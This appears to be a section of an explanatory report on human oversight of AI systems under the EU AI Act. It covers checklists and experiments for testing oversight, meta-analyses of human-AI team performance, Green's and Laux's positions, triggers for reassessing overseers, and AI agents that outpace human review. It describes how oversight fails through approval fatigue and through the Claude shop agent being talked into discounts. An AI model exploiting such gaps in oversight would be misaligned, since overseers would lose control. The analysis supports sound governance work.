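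The EDPS checklist also includes regularly inserting anomalies into operators' work, as long as this does not impair their performance or affect anyone else. An agency could add a few invented claims to the ordinary queue, block them from leading to any payment or refusal, and tell caseworkers beforehand that it does this. This would measure everyday attention better than a scheduled test does. If the agency cannot reliably block the invented claims, it should use them only in a test environment.

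### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe checklists as one option for an organisation or auditor. A checklist turns the law into items to tick, such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but auditors may assume that oversight works when they have confirmed only that its parts are present. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items on overseers' skills, their shifts and so on.

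An experiment can test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly, or compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Langer and colleagues regard such experiments as real evidence of effectiveness, but running and interpreting them takes expertise, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. A reliable conclusion often needs several studies. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after the software or the staff change.

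One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment if a checklist leaves the matter unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as it would at an agency where every caseworker has a certificate and a stop button but no time to read. It makes more sense to use the checklist first to find what is missing, since there is little point in testing someone who has no way to intervene, and then always run at least a small test.

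Langer and colleagues expect the uncertainty to affect small businesses most, since they cannot afford a compliance department and may delay using AI as a result. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

A small deployer can protect itself against both problems with modest effort. The personnel manager at the firm with 60 employees already writes her own shortlist before she opens the tool's ranking, which is effectively a blind comparison. If she keeps both lists and notes why they differ, she has a record of the tool's errors and of when she changed her mind because of it. Someone else can then reread 30 applications a year without seeing either list, which takes about three hours. The firm should write down beforehand what would count as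 a failure, such as two qualified applicants whom both she and the tool missed.

Having a second reader check thirty applications can reveal a gross failure of oversight, but it cannot show that oversight works well, because the true error rate could be nearly 10 per cent even if the reader finds nothing wrong. To learn about smaller failures, the firm has to ask the provider how overseers at other customers performed in tests, and with what kinds of error. A provider that has tested only the software's accuracy cannot answer this.

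### How people and AI perform together

Much of the case for oversight rests on the assumption that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. The EDPS lists this assumption as flawed, and many experiments now bear on it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

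The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as most overseers do. For tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically different from zero.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People classifying images of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. This may be because people who are good at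 a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

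Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

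Neither analysis tests oversight in the AI Act's sense. The experiments measured average performance, whereas an overseer may be worth having to catch the one disastrous output in 10,000, which hardly affects an average. The Act also prohibits running a high-risk system without human oversight. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a person improves a system's decisions simply by having the final say.

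A deployer can test whether oversight improves decisions by giving the same 200 old cases to staff alone, to the system alone, and to other staff who use the system. If the staff using the system do worse than the system alone, they should learn which kinds of case they judge better than it does, such as claims from people with irregular incomes, and concentrate on those. They would keep the power to override the system in any case.

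### Green's objection and Laux's answer

Green goes further and argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches protects people.

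In real use, police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Oversight is also difficult in principle, since organisations usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

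Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the technology was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because a rule required a person to confirm each match, the people who chose the system could avoid the question of whether to use it at all. Green adds that even perfect overseers would not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and might make it harder to oppose.

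As an alternative, Green proposes that a public body should have to justify a system before using it, in two stages:

1. The body writes a report on whether an algorithm suits the decision at all. The more a decision depends on individual discretion, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller its role should be. If people are to oversee it, the report must include experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, showing that they can. It must also include a plan for monitoring them afterwards.
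2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the system.

Johann Laux agrees that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and also wants evidence that they can do the job. But Laux relies more on designing the institution around those weaknesses. Besides limited terms and joint decisions, Laux proposes splitting powers between bodies that check one another, giving affected people a way to appeal, and publishing how oversight works and how well overseers perform. Laux wants to build distrust into oversight on the model of democracy, where elections and courts make governments more trustworthy because they do not depend on officials' good behaviour.

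Green's evidence shows that oversight often fails when an institution just adds a person and gives them discretion, but not that every arrangement fails. Green acknowledges that staff at the American child protection hotline caught many wrong scores, and leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. Much of the evidence also concerns American courts and police, where the overseers were judges and officers with strong views of their own.

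Laux's proposal is theoretical, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is more convincing on incentives than on competence. An appeal or an outside reviewer can expose a caseworker who approves everything to please her manager, but neither gives her the ability to recognise a wrong output. Laux also points out a limit to Green's demand for proof. An experiment can show whether overseers prevent injuries, but it can show whether they make decisions fairer only if people first agree on what is fair.

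Article 26 requires deployers in the EU to assign overseers, so they cannot replace oversight with Green's approach, but they can voluntarily adopt its first stage. A public agency that has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment must already describe how it will implement oversight, and it could add the results of a trial with its own caseworkers. Laux's measures can then help keep oversight trustworthy after the trial. If the trial fails, the agency should not buy the system in the hope that publishing reports will make up for the failure.

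### Events that should reopen the choice of overseers

A trial tests oversight only with the system, staff and workload in place at the time. The EDPS checklist includes re-evaluating the oversight arrangement whenever the system changes, and the draft European standard has a clause on reviewing assignments. An update or other event does not necessarily require replacing the overseers, but the organisation should check each time whether they can still do the job.

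- After a system update, overseers may need more than fresh training. If the new version does something new, such as proposing amounts as well as eligibility, the job may need knowledge that the present overseers never had.
- When the volume of cases rises, the time per case usually falls. An agency that has measured how long a proper review takes can set a trigger, for example a week in which the average falls more than 10 per cent below that figure. It then needs more overseers or fewer cases.
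- When staff leave, the loss can be larger than the headcount suggests. If the only analyst who can read the logs resigns, systemic oversight stops even though every caseworker is still at their desk. The organisation should check each role that the person filled, including the informal ones, and test the successor before the handover if it can.
- After an incident or a near miss, investigators should find out whether the overseer could have seen the problem, had the power to act and had time to do so. Only if all three were true does the choice of person become the likely cause.

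Gradual changes may not set off any of these triggers. The people applying for benefits can change over a year, and overseers can slowly come to trust the system too much. Reopening the choice on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, catches some of these changes. A monthly blind review will catch more, because a rise in missed errors is a reason to reopen the choice.

### When nobody can oversee the system

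Sometimes the tests show that no available person can do the job, however well the organisation selects and trains them. This is much more common with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, writing to people and changing records, with little human direction.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce steps and reasoning faster than people can meaningfully review them. Agents often ask for permission as they work, and users who receive one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on agents get less practice at the work and become worse at checking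 it. They base their argument on existing research, some of it on older automation, and recommend deliberate pauses, rotation and training to slow the decline.

Pauses and training cannot solve the problem of having too much to check. Suppose an agent handles 600 benefit claims a day and takes 40 steps on each. Spending 15 seconds on each of the 24,000 steps would take 100 hours, or 20 caseworkers with five hours of review time a day. If only two steps per claim have lasting effects, such as changing a payment and sending the decision, 12 caseworkers could spend three minutes on each of those steps. But they would not see a document that the agent misread or deleted at an earlier step unless the software showed it to them.

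Reviewing single actions also misses failures that build up over time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money over the month. Later models did better in Anthropic's own offices, but then lost more than $1,000 in a newspaper's offices. Someone approving each sale might well have thought every discount was reasonable.

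Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's oversight rules suit agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, though not all are high-risk. An agent that decides benefit claims would be high-risk, so Article 14 would require that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of several agents, and leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight is not achievable. A deployer in that position has to set limits in advance, use the system for less, or not use it.

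Setting limits in advance lets people make decisions when they have time to think. The agency might let the agent read files but not delete them, cap the payments it can change in an hour, and have the software halt the agent when a claim falls outside the conditions in which the agency tested it. The EDPS considers such safeguards necessary even where operators know a system's weaknesses. It cites the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla whose autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The agency can also hold every decision for a day before it takes effect, which gives people hours rather than seconds to react but delays payments.

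People still have to choose the limits, test that they hold and review what the agent did within them. Limits also stop only the harms that somebody foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. If no person could step in while a high-risk system ran, limits alone would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14.

Narrower use is often the better choice. The agent could collect documents and point out contradictions between them, while a caseworker decides the claim. She would review one file at her own pace instead of following 40 steps at the agent's speed. This gives up part of the saving. It also works only if she can check the file against the original documents, because otherwise she depends on what the agent selected.

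The same reasoning applies to slower systems whose overseers no longer decide anything. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers could disagree with it, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed it. Where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. A deployer that would not let the system decide alone should either change the oversight until tests show that overseers catch errors, or withdraw the system.

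An agency should not deploy a system when a mistake would do serious and lasting harm, nobody could intervene in time, and no limit on the system would reliably prevent that harm. It may also be right not to deploy a system when its overseers do their job very well. If blind review confirms that caseworkers rightly override 15 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system makes too many mistakes, even though the caseworkers are good at catching them. Green would have the agency stop using an algorithm that nobody can improve enough, and the EDPS would keep such a system out of production until somebody has fixed it. Until then, the caseworkers can decide the claims themselves.
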